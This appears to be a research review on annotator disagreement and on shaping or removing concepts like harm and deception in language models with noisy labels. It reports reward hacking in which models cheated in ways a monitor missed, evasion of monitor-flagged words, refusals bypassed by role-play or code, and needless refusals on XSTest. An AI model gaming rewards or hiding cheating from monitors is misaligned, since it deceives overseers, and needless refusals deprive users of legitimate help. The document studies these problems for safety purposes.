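In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), members of a small research team labelled toxic text and were consistent 86–91% of the time on average, so s was about 0.1. Gordon and colleagues' annotators disagreed about toxicity 36% of the time. These figures give d = (0.36 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.33. On these assumptions, accidental answers would explain only a small part of the disagreement.

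Crowd workers may be less consistent than researchers, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With s = 0.32, the same calculation gives d = 0.11, so most of the 36% disagreement would occur even among people with identical views. Those comparisons were about general preference, not harm, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on how often people change their own answers, which few datasets record.

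Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested directly for inconsistency in harm ratings by comparing how each annotator rated the two prompts in three pairs from PluriHarms that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to increase its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. With only three pairs, the result depends heavily on whether readers agree that the prompts in each pair are equivalent.

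Their explanation adds to Oesterling and colleagues' list the possibility that some people have no settled view. These people may answer because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A soft label would treat answers like these as part of a real disagreement between people.

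Removing inconsistent annotators for quality control also shifts the harm labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits did little to predict inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it in advance.

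People's standards can also settle with practice. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and on a set of 250 texts the correlation between any two of them was at most 0.24. When two of them scored the same texts again, their correlation rose to 0.68, and each one's new scores agreed more with the other's than with their own earlier ones. So their first disagreement did not come from two firm standards, though people may hold firmer views about harm than about subjectivity.

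Asking annotators the same question again can't detect a stable misunderstanding, because someone who always judges the user's message instead of the reply will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one annotator may always read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

### Letting annotators discuss

Discussion can reveal that two people were answering different questions. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) first separated individual doubt from disagreement by asking annotators for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. An annotator who would accept any toxicity score from 2 to 6 is unsure. If one annotator accepts 1 to 2 and another accepts 5 to 6, both are fairly sure but disagree.

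Chen and Zhang collected such ranges for 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. For disputed comments, small groups talked online and wrote a guideline to prevent similar disputes. New annotators then rated the comments using these guidelines. Disagreement fell by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth of comments. In a parallel task, where annotators rated how similar two words are, it fell by 22.2%.

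The drop might have been larger if unclear rules had caused most of the disagreement over toxicity. But a guideline that strangers write after a short online chat may not be very good, and a tenth of 50 comments is only five. Comments chosen for unusually high disagreement also tend to show less of it when measured again, regardless of what happens in between.

Chen and Zhang separately tested the effect of adding context, such as the comment to which someone was replying. This reduced individual annotators' doubt by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of comments. When every comment came with context, however, disagreement rose by 3.5%, perhaps because more information can make people surer of different answers. Context sometimes reduces disagreement instead, by supplying a fact that annotators lacked. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites disagreement of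 up to 71% over hate speech in conflict zones. Discussion among local experts brought out the context and helped to resolve the disagreement.

People can know a definition and still disagree. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech had an agreement of 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement, but that doesn't prove that unclear rules caused the original disagreement. The guidelines specified which standard to apply, so they would have hidden differences in values as effectively as they removed confusion.

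To separate these causes, a developer could ask annotators two questions after giving them a detailed rule: whether the rule flags the text, and whether it should. Suppose an annotator has flagged a chatbot for changing the subject after a hateful remark, and the developer's policy allows this. Several follow-ups, in order, would help to identify the reason:

| Likely reason for the flag | What happens |
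|---|---|
| A slip | The annotator withdraws the flag when asked again |
| Judging the user's message | The flag stays until a reminder to judge only the reply |
| Unclear rules | The flag stays until the annotator reads the detailed rule, which they find reasonable |
| Different values | The annotator agrees that the rule allows the reply, but says the rule is wrong |

Someone with no settled view might fit any row, depending on the day, so the developer would need to repeat the questions. People may also accept a rule out of deference to whoever wrote it. A developer could limit the work by using the procedure on a small sample of disputed texts before deciding how to combine the labels for the rest.

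## Whether a few noisy labels can place an abstract concept

Finding out why annotators disagree takes a lot of work, and a developer could skip most of it if shaping worked well with bad labels. Fraser and Wielopolski's method tolerated noisy labels for colours, so they suggest that rough labels for whole passages may be enough to anchor a concept in a language model. Shilov and colleagues recommend gradient masking particularly where labelling errors are unavoidable.

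The hope that a few noisy labels will be enough depends on the labels only having to start the process. Once a model has begun to represent a concept in the reserved place, it may represent similar unlabelled examples there too. If the model can work out the concept from a few examples, how annotators label the borderline cases might not matter much.

### Removing red from a colour model

With about 83 labels among 96,064 samples, Fraser and Wielopolski placed red on the reserved direction in all 60 training runs. They then removed it either by suppression, which subtracts the red part at run time, or by ablation, which zeroes the weights for that direction. They also compared models trained only with the pull toward the anchor to models also trained with repulsion. The table shows the increase in error when the model rebuilds each colour.

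| Colour | Pull only: suppression | Pull only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four tests harmed the model's reconstruction of lime, purple, black, grey or white. A model that reconstructed pure red as mid-grey would have an error of 0.25, and one that answered with a random colour would average 0.33, so the removals left the model with little or no ability to reconstruct red.

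Cyan is the opposite of red, and without repulsion its representation ended up at the negative end of the red direction. Suppression acts only on representations that point toward red, so it didn't affect cyan, but ablation removed both colors. Repulsion prevented this by moving representations off the direction before the anchor pulled red onto it. A language model might similarly represent emphatic honesty at the opposite end from deception, and ablating deception could then remove both if the developer hadn't cleared the direction first.

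The figures in the table come from the most selective of the best models. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it, where 1 is perfect prediction. Across all 60 runs, selectivity was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression but 0.86 ± 0.15 for ablation. A developer who wants to delete deception from a model has no measure of similarity to deception to help pick the best run, and could rarely afford to train a large model 60 times.

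They also anchored hue, which needs more than one dimension. They used labels for vivid colours to confine it to two dimensions, then deleted both. The model could no longer rebuild red, lime, cyan or purple properly, but it still rebuilt black, grey and white. This is mildly encouraging for a concept like harm, which may also need several dimensions.

The experiments don't compare cleaner or noisier sets of labels, so they provide less evidence about noise than the word "robustness" suggests. They show only that one fairly mild kind of sloppy labelling was acceptable.

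### Red in a small language model

In 2026, Fraser anchored red in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model learned to complete equations involving 216 colours, such as red + blue = purple. It was given only the colours' names, yet it arranged them internally much as they are arranged in RGB.

The program labelled whole equations, about 0.12% of them. Equations with pure red made up 31% of the labelled ones, and the ten reddest colours accounted for 85%. With the anchor loss alone, red moved to the reserved direction, but the other colours moved with it. Adding repulsion separated red from the other colours again.

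The labels covered every token in an equation, which caused another problem. When Fraser averaged the pull toward the anchor over all the tokens, even the plus and equals signs aligned with it if the first colour was red. Mellowmax, which concentrates the pull on the tokens already closest to the anchor, kept most of the alignment on the red term. The anchored models' accuracy stayed within 0.02 of an ordinary model's.

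So labelling a whole line can place a concept without marking the exact word. But "red" is the same token in every equation, whereas lies have no token in common. Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete red in these models when he reported the results.

### Forests, California and viruses

Experiments with gradient routing used ordinary text from the start. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They then withheld labels from some of those stories. Whenever any labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than data filtering, in which a developer discards the labelled stories and trains on the rest. But gradient routing also worsened performance on other stories, and this loss grew with the amount of text they routed.

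Labelling a single word affected related words in a model with 303 million parameters. During training, the word "California" could update only one number in the representation at the chosen layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which were not labelled.

In an even larger model, with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part at first made the model's predictions worse on all text. Brief retraining repaired most of the damage on ordinary text, where the loss ended 0.03 above the original. On texts about hazardous biology, the loss was still 0.18 higher, even after the model had retrained on two such texts. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation lowered that increase only to 0.17, so the deletion had removed more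 than the model's ability to predict the labelled words.

Whether this spread is good depends on what the developer wanted. It is useful if a few labels for viruses also capture the rest of virology. But if labelling California also captures Oregon, labelling deception might capture either deception that nobody labelled or fiction and diplomacy.

### When most of the Spanish has labels

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels more precisely, using their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

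With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained on no Spanish. Filtering that missed the same 1% worked noticeably less well. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved parameters were deleted, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. Shilov and colleagues call this fraction leakage. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, whereas filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition.

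Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that continued at much larger sizes, missing labels would matter less in the models that developers most want to control. But a trend across an eightfold range of sizes is weak evidence about a model more than a thousand times larger.

Randomly chosen English stories were also marked as Spanish to test the effect of wrong labels. SGTM still removed Spanish better than filtering did, unless the labels caught every Spanish story. Its advantage was greatest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. The SGTM model was usually worse at English than the filtered model, though the difference shrank as the labels got less accurate.

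### Biology on Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gave each article one topic, so an article on medicine could contain plenty of biology without a biology label.

The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well on each subject. The table shows the difference from a full training run.

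| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% less | 95–96% less | 99% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% less | 67% less | 38% less |
| Other subjects | 10% more | 15% more | 5% less |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute (Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 6%). The models trained on filtered data did better on other subjects because their whole compute budget went to the remaining articles.

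The biology knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture that included biology, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of the mixture to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard removal procedure needed only 13 million. The trade-off between removal and general performance was similar when they removed military topics instead of biology.

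These are good results for imperfect labels. But the main measure was how well the models predicted text, and the models were too small to show whether a dangerous ability was gone.

### Why missed examples do so little damage

Cloud and colleagues call the explanation absorption. Training on labelled texts first builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. When the model processes a similar text without a label, those features are already active and help predict it. This leaves little error for the other parameters to correct, so they learn little from the text.

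A comparison method supports this account. It gave each group of stories its own module and ran only one module per layer at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the module for ordinary text, and the reserved module did not run on them. The method failed unless every forest story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly. They showed new stories to a model trained with perfect labels, without masking anything, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters relative to their size. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters, and English stories mainly changed the ordinary ones. But the updates to the ordinary parameters were only slightly larger from English than from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates also matters, so the mechanism is not fully understood.

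### Clear concepts and random mistakes

Red, Spanish and biology all have clear cores. People may argue about whether burgundy is red or biochemistry is biology, but some shades are clearly red, and a Spanish story is recognisable within a few words. These categories also help a model predict text. It can't predict the next word of a story well without representing whether the story is in English or Spanish, so the labels only have to determine where the model represents a distinction it would learn anyway.

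A model may well learn to represent deception too, since knowing that a character is lying helps predict what the character says next. But the model's category is less likely to have the same boundary as the annotators'. Annotators disagree about what counts as harm, so the model's boundary for harm would have to match one annotator's or be a compromise between several.

The pattern of missing labels also favoured the method. Shilov and colleagues withheld labels from Spanish stories without singling out any kind, so every kind of story probably had labelled counterparts. Suppose that 40% of deceptive passages mislead by omission. If annotators miss 40% of all deceptive passages at random, they still label 60% of the omissions. If they catch every outright lie but no omissions, they also miss 40%, but the model gets no labelled omissions. Absorption would then have to move omissions to the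 reserved place based only on their resemblance to lies.

### Labels with a blind spot

Cloud and colleagues ran an early test of such gaps in a simple game. An agent moved around a grid and was supposed to reach a diamond but not a ghost. The training program could check which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see when a square was under observation. When trained with ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts under observation and to head for nearby ghosts otherwise. With gradient routing, one part of the network learned to reach the diamond and another learned to reach the ghost. Using only the diamond part, the agent did as well at a 5% checking rate as the other methods did at 30%.

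The closest test in language models is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In the main task, the language model Qwen3-8B had to write an arithmetic expression in code and a function to test it. The model could cheat by writing a test that anything would pass, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or swapping the problem for an easier one. The monitor that supplied the labels always caught the first kind of cheating and never caught the other two.

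When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the model stopped writing empty tests but removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of its answers. Anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped. In their method, flagged answers kept their full reward but updated only a reserved set of added parameters. Until they deleted these parameters, the model cheated with empty tests up to 38% of the time. Afterwards, it hardly cheated at all and solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. A version that added and deleted the same parameters but ignored the monitor's flags still cheated about 22% of the time, so the labels contributed.

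The result shows the advantage of using labels to control where a model learns something without punishing it. It is weaker evidence that labelling one form of a concept also captures the others. Training still rewarded the visible form of cheating, so there was no pressure on the model to switch to hidden forms, and the unflagged kinds never became common during training.

Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments bear more directly on that question. In one, a model answered simple questions and earned an improper bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor did not flag "indeed". Ordinary training led the model to use both words, and training with penalties led it to always use "indeed". Their method, combined with penalties that applied only while the reserved parameters were off, suppressed both. But "actually" and "indeed", which do nearly the same job in a sentence,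 have much more in common than a false statement and a careful omission.

### Labels that flag the wrong thing

Annotators can consistently miss some examples of a concept, and they can also consistently flag texts that don't contain it. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that texts with more features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic in several widely used datasets. Models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators flagged these tweets less often when told they were in that dialect, so some of the flags probably came from misreading it.

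The problem extends beyond dialect. Cloud and colleagues note that automatic toxicity filters can remove valuable text from marginalised groups.

Suppose annotators flag 10% of harmless posts in African American English as toxic, and 5% of other harmless posts. Repulsion with a threshold of 0.07 would cancel the pull on the other posts, but harmless posts in the dialect would still have a net pull of 0.03λ toward the anchor for toxicity. A developer who deleted the anchor might damage the model's ability to understand or write the dialect. A monitor would also raise more false alarms about people who use the dialect.

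Absorption, which helps make up for missed examples of the concept, could make this mistake worse. If training on flagged posts makes the reserved parameters respond to the dialect, unlabelled posts in the same dialect will tend to update those parameters too.

The colour, Spanish and cheating experiments did not deliberately introduce such errors. The wrong red labels mostly fell on similar shades, the wrong Spanish labels fell on English stories at random, and the cheating monitor flagged only real cheating. The Wikipedia classifier probably made some systematic mistakes, but Shilov and colleagues did not measure the effect of those mistakes separately.

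### Harmfulness or familiar wording

Deletion can also appear to work because the test resembles the training data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this for harmfulness in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* Their models had already learned language, so the study does not test shaping representations from the start of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with two methods that learn changes to its representations, using 10,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 helpful ones.

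The model failed to refuse familiar kinds of harmful requests only 6% of the time with one method and 2.5% with the other. When the requests came in unfamiliar forms, such as role-play or code, the failure rates were about 44% and 45%, respectively. A good representation of harm should apply whatever form a request takes. These interventions seem to have depended partly on the form of the training requests, although the model may sometimes have represented a request as harmful and still failed to refuse it.

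A Qwen model fine-tuned in the same way also made errors in the other direction, refusing 32.8% of safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. It still failed to refuse 40% of harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the training refusals to name what was harmful about each request, the Llama model's failures on unfamiliar forms fell to 22% and 10%. Failures rose again when every refusal instead gave the same generic reason, such as a violation of ethical guidelines. One label that records why a text is harmful may therefore be more useful than several labels that only mark it as harmful.

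They also argue that perfectly erasing a concept is impossible in general without destroying all other information. Their theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, one for harm and one for the topic. Replacing the harm number with its average erases harm and leaves the topic untouched. The difficulty is that harm may not be independent of everything else a developer wants to keep.

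Even a direction that works may affect traits other than the one it is named for. *Shifting the Gradient* (April 2026) covers experiments in which researchers add a direction for an unwanted trait to a model during fine-tuning, to keep the model from acquiring that trait. A direction for "evil" protected against both evil and sycophancy, while a direction for sycophancy protected only against sycophancy. A measure of how closely the training gradient lined up with a trait's direction predicted this result, which nobody could have predicted from the labels alone.

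The nearest thing to a test of shaping harmfulness during training is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). In this experiment, the whole reward came from a score for harmfulness that the researchers read from the model's own representation. Each token's cost was the harm that followed it,

G_t = Σ γ^k z_(t+k)

where z is the score at a token and γ gives less weight to harm further ahead. This reduced harmful answers on a separate benchmark while the original monitor continued to work. That is encouraging, because training against a monitor could easily have taught the model to hide harm from it. But the model already represented harmfulness before this training began, so the experiment doesn't show whether noisy labels can decide where a new model puts it.

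Safe answers don't show that a model has lost a concept. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models that refuse equally well and finds that hazardous concepts are more accessible inside some than others. A developer who has deleted an anchor for harm would therefore need to check whether the concept remains elsewhere in the representation, as well as checking what the model writes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

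A decisive test would vary random and systematic errors separately while keeping the number of wrong labels the same. The researcher would need texts whose correct labels are known, for example stories that state what each speaker knows and wants. Suppose there are 100,000 passages. Of these, 1,000 are deceptive (600 outright lies and 400 omissions) and 2,000 are honest but sarcastic. The researcher trains a model from scratch under each of these conditions:

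| Condition | Deceptive passages flagged | Honest passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | All 1,000 | None |
| Random misses | 600 chosen at random | None |
| Systematic misses | The 600 outright lies | None |
| Random false flags | All 1,000 | 1,000 chosen at random |
| Systematic false flags | All 1,000 | 1,000 sarcastic ones |

In both conditions with false flags, the labels are right half the time. When the false flags are random, only about 20 of the sarcastic passages get one, and the expected pull on sarcasm is 0.01λ, compared with 0.5λ when they are systematic. The two models should behave alike if shaping tolerates every kind of noise, but if it tolerates only random noise, the model trained with systematic false flags should put sarcasm in the place meant for deception.

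To find out whether the reserved direction or parameters encode deception or sarcasm, the researcher deletes them and tests the model on new passages that contain only one of the two.

| Test passage | If the model put deception there | If it put sarcasm there |
|---|---|---|
| Earnest lie | The model gets worse | No change |
| Honest sarcasm | No change | The model gets worse |
| Sarcastic lie | The model gets worse | The model gets worse |
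| Earnest and honest | No change | No change |

The earnest lies and the honest sarcasm are the most informative cases, because a test set in which every lie was sarcastic couldn't distinguish deception from sarcasm. Omissions need a separate test, since ablating a model trained only on labelled lies might remove its concept of lies but not of omissions. The researcher should also retrain each model briefly to see how quickly deception returns, and repeat each condition several times, because the results of ablation varied so much between runs even for red.

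A control that anchors an irrelevant concept is also worth including. If it removes deception just as well, the test passages are too easy to tell apart. In one attempt to identify cheating without labels, a researcher used a direction calculated from pairs of honest and cheating solutions to choose which gradients to route. Cheating fell from 32% to zero, but it also fell to zero with a direction that distinguished vampires from werewolves. The examples of cheating had come from a different source than the model's own answers, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them. In a corrected version of the task, none of the directions identified cheating reliably.

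A story can't supply the correct label for harm in the same way. The researcher could instead write a detailed policy, treat the labels it gives as correct, and add errors to them on purpose. One set of errors could copy the dialect bias in real toxicity labels, and another could imitate a group of strict annotators who consistently apply a different policy. Even if those annotators label carefully, their labels will be systematically wrong under the researcher's policy. The test would show how large a minority has to be before its standard starts to move the concept.

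## Whether language models can supply the labels

People can't read enough text to label a pretraining corpus, the collection of text from which a language model first learns. Madsen and colleagues split the corpus for Steerling-8B, their model with a concept bottleneck, into about 11 billion chunks of a few sentences each. If someone needed 30 seconds to decide whether a chunk was deceptive, checking every chunk for that one concept would take about 46,000 years of full-time work.

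An anchor needs fewer labels than a bottleneck because unlabelled text adds nothing to the anchor loss. But the colour runs used labels for nearly 0.1% of their samples, and the same share of 11 billion chunks would mean labelling more than 9 million.

The easiest automatic labels to produce come from a text's source. For example, a developer could label every reply to a known collection of malicious prompts as harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 6,000 prompts, about half of which had a "malicious" label from their source. At least 93% of the replies to those prompts were safe. If a developer trained an anchor for harmful replies on the source labels, at most 7% of its positive labels would be right. The labels therefore have to depend on the text itself, which at this scale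 requires a judge model.

### How Atlas labelled 1.5 trillion tokens

Atlas, the system that labelled the corpus for Steerling-8B, is the largest example so far. Madsen and colleagues sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million chunks. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, described each chunk with 10 to 15 short tags. For a passage about finding rare Pokémon, the tags covered the subject ("shiny-mechanics"), the purpose ("how-to"), the tone ("technical") and minor details ("streaks"). The team chose this model because it kept to the required format, and formatting errors in just 1% of its answers would have lost them nearly half a million chunks.

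Madsen and colleagues next turned the tags into a library of concepts. There were about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms. The researchers converted each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", had similar lists. They then grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 low-scoring clusters. Mistral then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.

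Madsen and colleagues also wrote three lists of labels themselves: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). For each chunk, a language model picked the relevant labels from each list.

Finally, they trained an annotator model about a fortieth the size of Mistral to label the rest of the corpus. They trained it on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, selected to include enough examples of rare concepts. To find a chunk's topics, the annotator converts the chunk into a vector and compares it with a vector for each concept. It uses simpler classifiers for the three short lists.

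### How well the labels fit the text

Madsen and colleagues used Mistral to rate the labels' relevance from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). They counted a score of 2, for a weak or tangential connection, as a success.

| Labels | Ratings | Average relevance | Scored at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% of ratings |
| Concepts derived from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% of ratings |
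| Concepts predicted by the small annotator | 4.9 million | 2.94 | 95.5% of chunks, on average |

The last row matters most for Steerling-8B, because the small annotator labelled that model's training data. An average rating near 3 means the concept was moderately present. Labels of that quality are good enough for finding texts on a topic, but less so for training, because a label for a tangential concept has the same effect as one for the main theme. The ratings also cover only the labels the annotator assigned, so they don't show how often it missed a concept.

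Mistral rated labels derived from its own tags, but its ratings don't seem to have been inflated. On samples of 50 chunks, people scored the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did. The greater risk is that Mistral gets a particular concept wrong and the error passes every check. Mistral wrote the tags, named the concepts and rated the labels, and Madsen and colleagues later used it to judge whether the concepts inside Steerling-8B matched their names.

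### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can invent a plausible name for almost any group of texts. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested whether people would find the same concepts without seeing Mistral's names. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how much more common a word is in chunks with the concept than in all chunks. If "ballot" appears in 5% of chunks about state elections and 0.1% of all chunks, its lift is 50.

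In the first phase, nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave a clear yes (4 or 5) in 55% of cases, a borderline 3 in 27%, and a 1 or 2 in 17%.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

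| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| A person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

People preferred Atlas's name for a group of related words to another person's in 62% of comparisons, counting ties as half. This is good evidence that Mistral can name such groups. But nobody read the text chunks, so the study doesn't test whether Atlas labels them correctly.

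### Topics are easier than judgements

Most of Atlas's concepts are topics, and Madsen and colleagues give "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine" as typical examples. About 38% of the concepts belong to science, 15% to technology and 15% to the social sciences. The human study used ten concepts from each of the nine largest branches of the library classification, and ten from all the others combined.

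Only eight of the 33,732 labels are alignment labels, so the average score per concept would barely change if all eight were wrong. These results therefore provide almost no evidence about evaluative concepts.

Such labels may also be worse, because they can favour texts that discuss a concept over texts that show it. If the word list for "deception" contained "lied", "fraud" and "hoax", people would easily name the concept, but those words are typical of texts *about* deception. A seller hiding the fact that a car has been in a crash would avoid them. Mistral's instructions for rating relevance have a similar problem. They allow for a concept that a text shows subtly, but give the highest score when the text explicitly discusses the concept or has it as a core theme. An honest article about insurance fraud would get the highest score, while the seller's advert might score 1.

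Tone is abstract too, but it should be easier to label than deception because it is usually visible in the wording. An annotator can see that a paragraph is formal without knowing anything about its author.

### Agreement on harmfulness

Mishra and colleagues compared a judge model directly with people. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether each reply complied with a malicious intent, and two people answered the same question for 1,050 replies. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72. The last three columns of this table were calculated from the published totals.

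| Annotators | Same label | Cohen's kappa | Both flagged | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, person B | 92.6% | 0.66 | 93 | 68 | 10 |
| Person A, Gemini | 95.4% | 0.83 | 138 | 23 | 25 |
| Person B, Gemini | 92.6% | 0.67 | 94 | 9 | 69 |

Gemini agreed with person A more than the two people agreed with each other, mainly because person B flagged far fewer replies (103, compared with 161 for person A and 163 for Gemini). Person B seems to have had a higher threshold for harm, since the other two also flagged nearly everything that person B did. A developer who used Gemini's labels would get something close to person A's standard, but the agreement between them doesn't show that this standard is better.

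Agreement may also be worse outside the sample. Gemini flagged 15.5% of these 1,050 replies but only 3.7% of the full collection of 41,944, so the sample contains an unusually large share of harmful replies. Person A flagged 23 of the 887 replies that Gemini had passed, or 2.6%. If the sample is otherwise typical, person A would also flag about 1,050 of the 40,409 replies that Gemini passed in the full collection. Gemini would have made about 1,300 correct flags, so it would have missed almost half of the replies that person A considered harmful.

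Judges built specifically for safety also disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Kathleen Fraser (2026) ran three of them on five models' answers to harmful questions. The kappa between LlamaGuard and WildGuard's classifier was 0.66, but ShieldGemma's kappas with those two were only 0.47 and 0.48.

Overall, the three judges flagged similar shares of the answers, between 14% and 20%. The differences appear within categories:

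| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of these policies is specifically about fraud, which is probably why ShieldGemma flagged so little of it. If a developer trained an anchor for harm on ShieldGemma's labels, answers that help with fraud would have almost no influence on the anchor, however many texts ShieldGemma labelled.

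### Agreement on deception

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, gave four judge models the same rubric for deception. To flag a response, a judge had to identify who would be misled, what they would wrongly believe, and the evidence that this was deliberate. The rubric also listed ten other explanations to consider, such as an honest mistake or obvious fiction. The judges could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. They labelled 600 responses, half of which the main judge, GPT-5-Nano, had already flagged.

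| Judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-Nano, GPT-5.6-luna | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-Nano, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 |

Gemini's agreement with GPT-5-Nano is low mostly because Gemini applied a stricter threshold. The published scores imply that Gemini flagged about 150 responses, half as many as GPT-5-Nano, and that GPT-5-Nano also flagged nearly all of those. Thresholds don't explain the other disagreements. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 280 responses, close to GPT-5-Nano's 300, but the two models labelled 110 responses differently. Even with a detailed rubric, the judges were not interchangeable.

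GPT-5-Nano had an F1 of 0.92 for deceptive responses, measured against the majority label from human annotators. This score can't be compared directly with a kappa, because the two are different scales and F1 is easier to raise when positive cases are common. The precision and recall in the study imply that people labelled about two thirds of the responses deceptive, and the same results correspond to a kappa of about 0.75.

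People and the model judges also had different instructions. Asad and colleagues told people to label a response deceptive if it would leave the reader with a misleading impression, and not to infer intent. The rubric required GPT-5-Nano to find evidence of intent. A high F1 shows that the two sets of instructions usually led to the same label for these responses, but not that GPT-5-Nano can recognise intent.

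### What happens to the unclear cases

The F1 of 0.92 also excludes every response that people had labelled "unclear". That is reasonable for checking whether a judge gets clear cases right, but a developer who uses the judge on a whole corpus will get labels for the unclear cases too.

Suppose people find 80 of 100 responses clear, and the judge matches their labels on 74 of those. Its reported agreement is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%. If later evidence settled the other 20 and the judge was right on half of them, its agreement on all 100 would be 84%.

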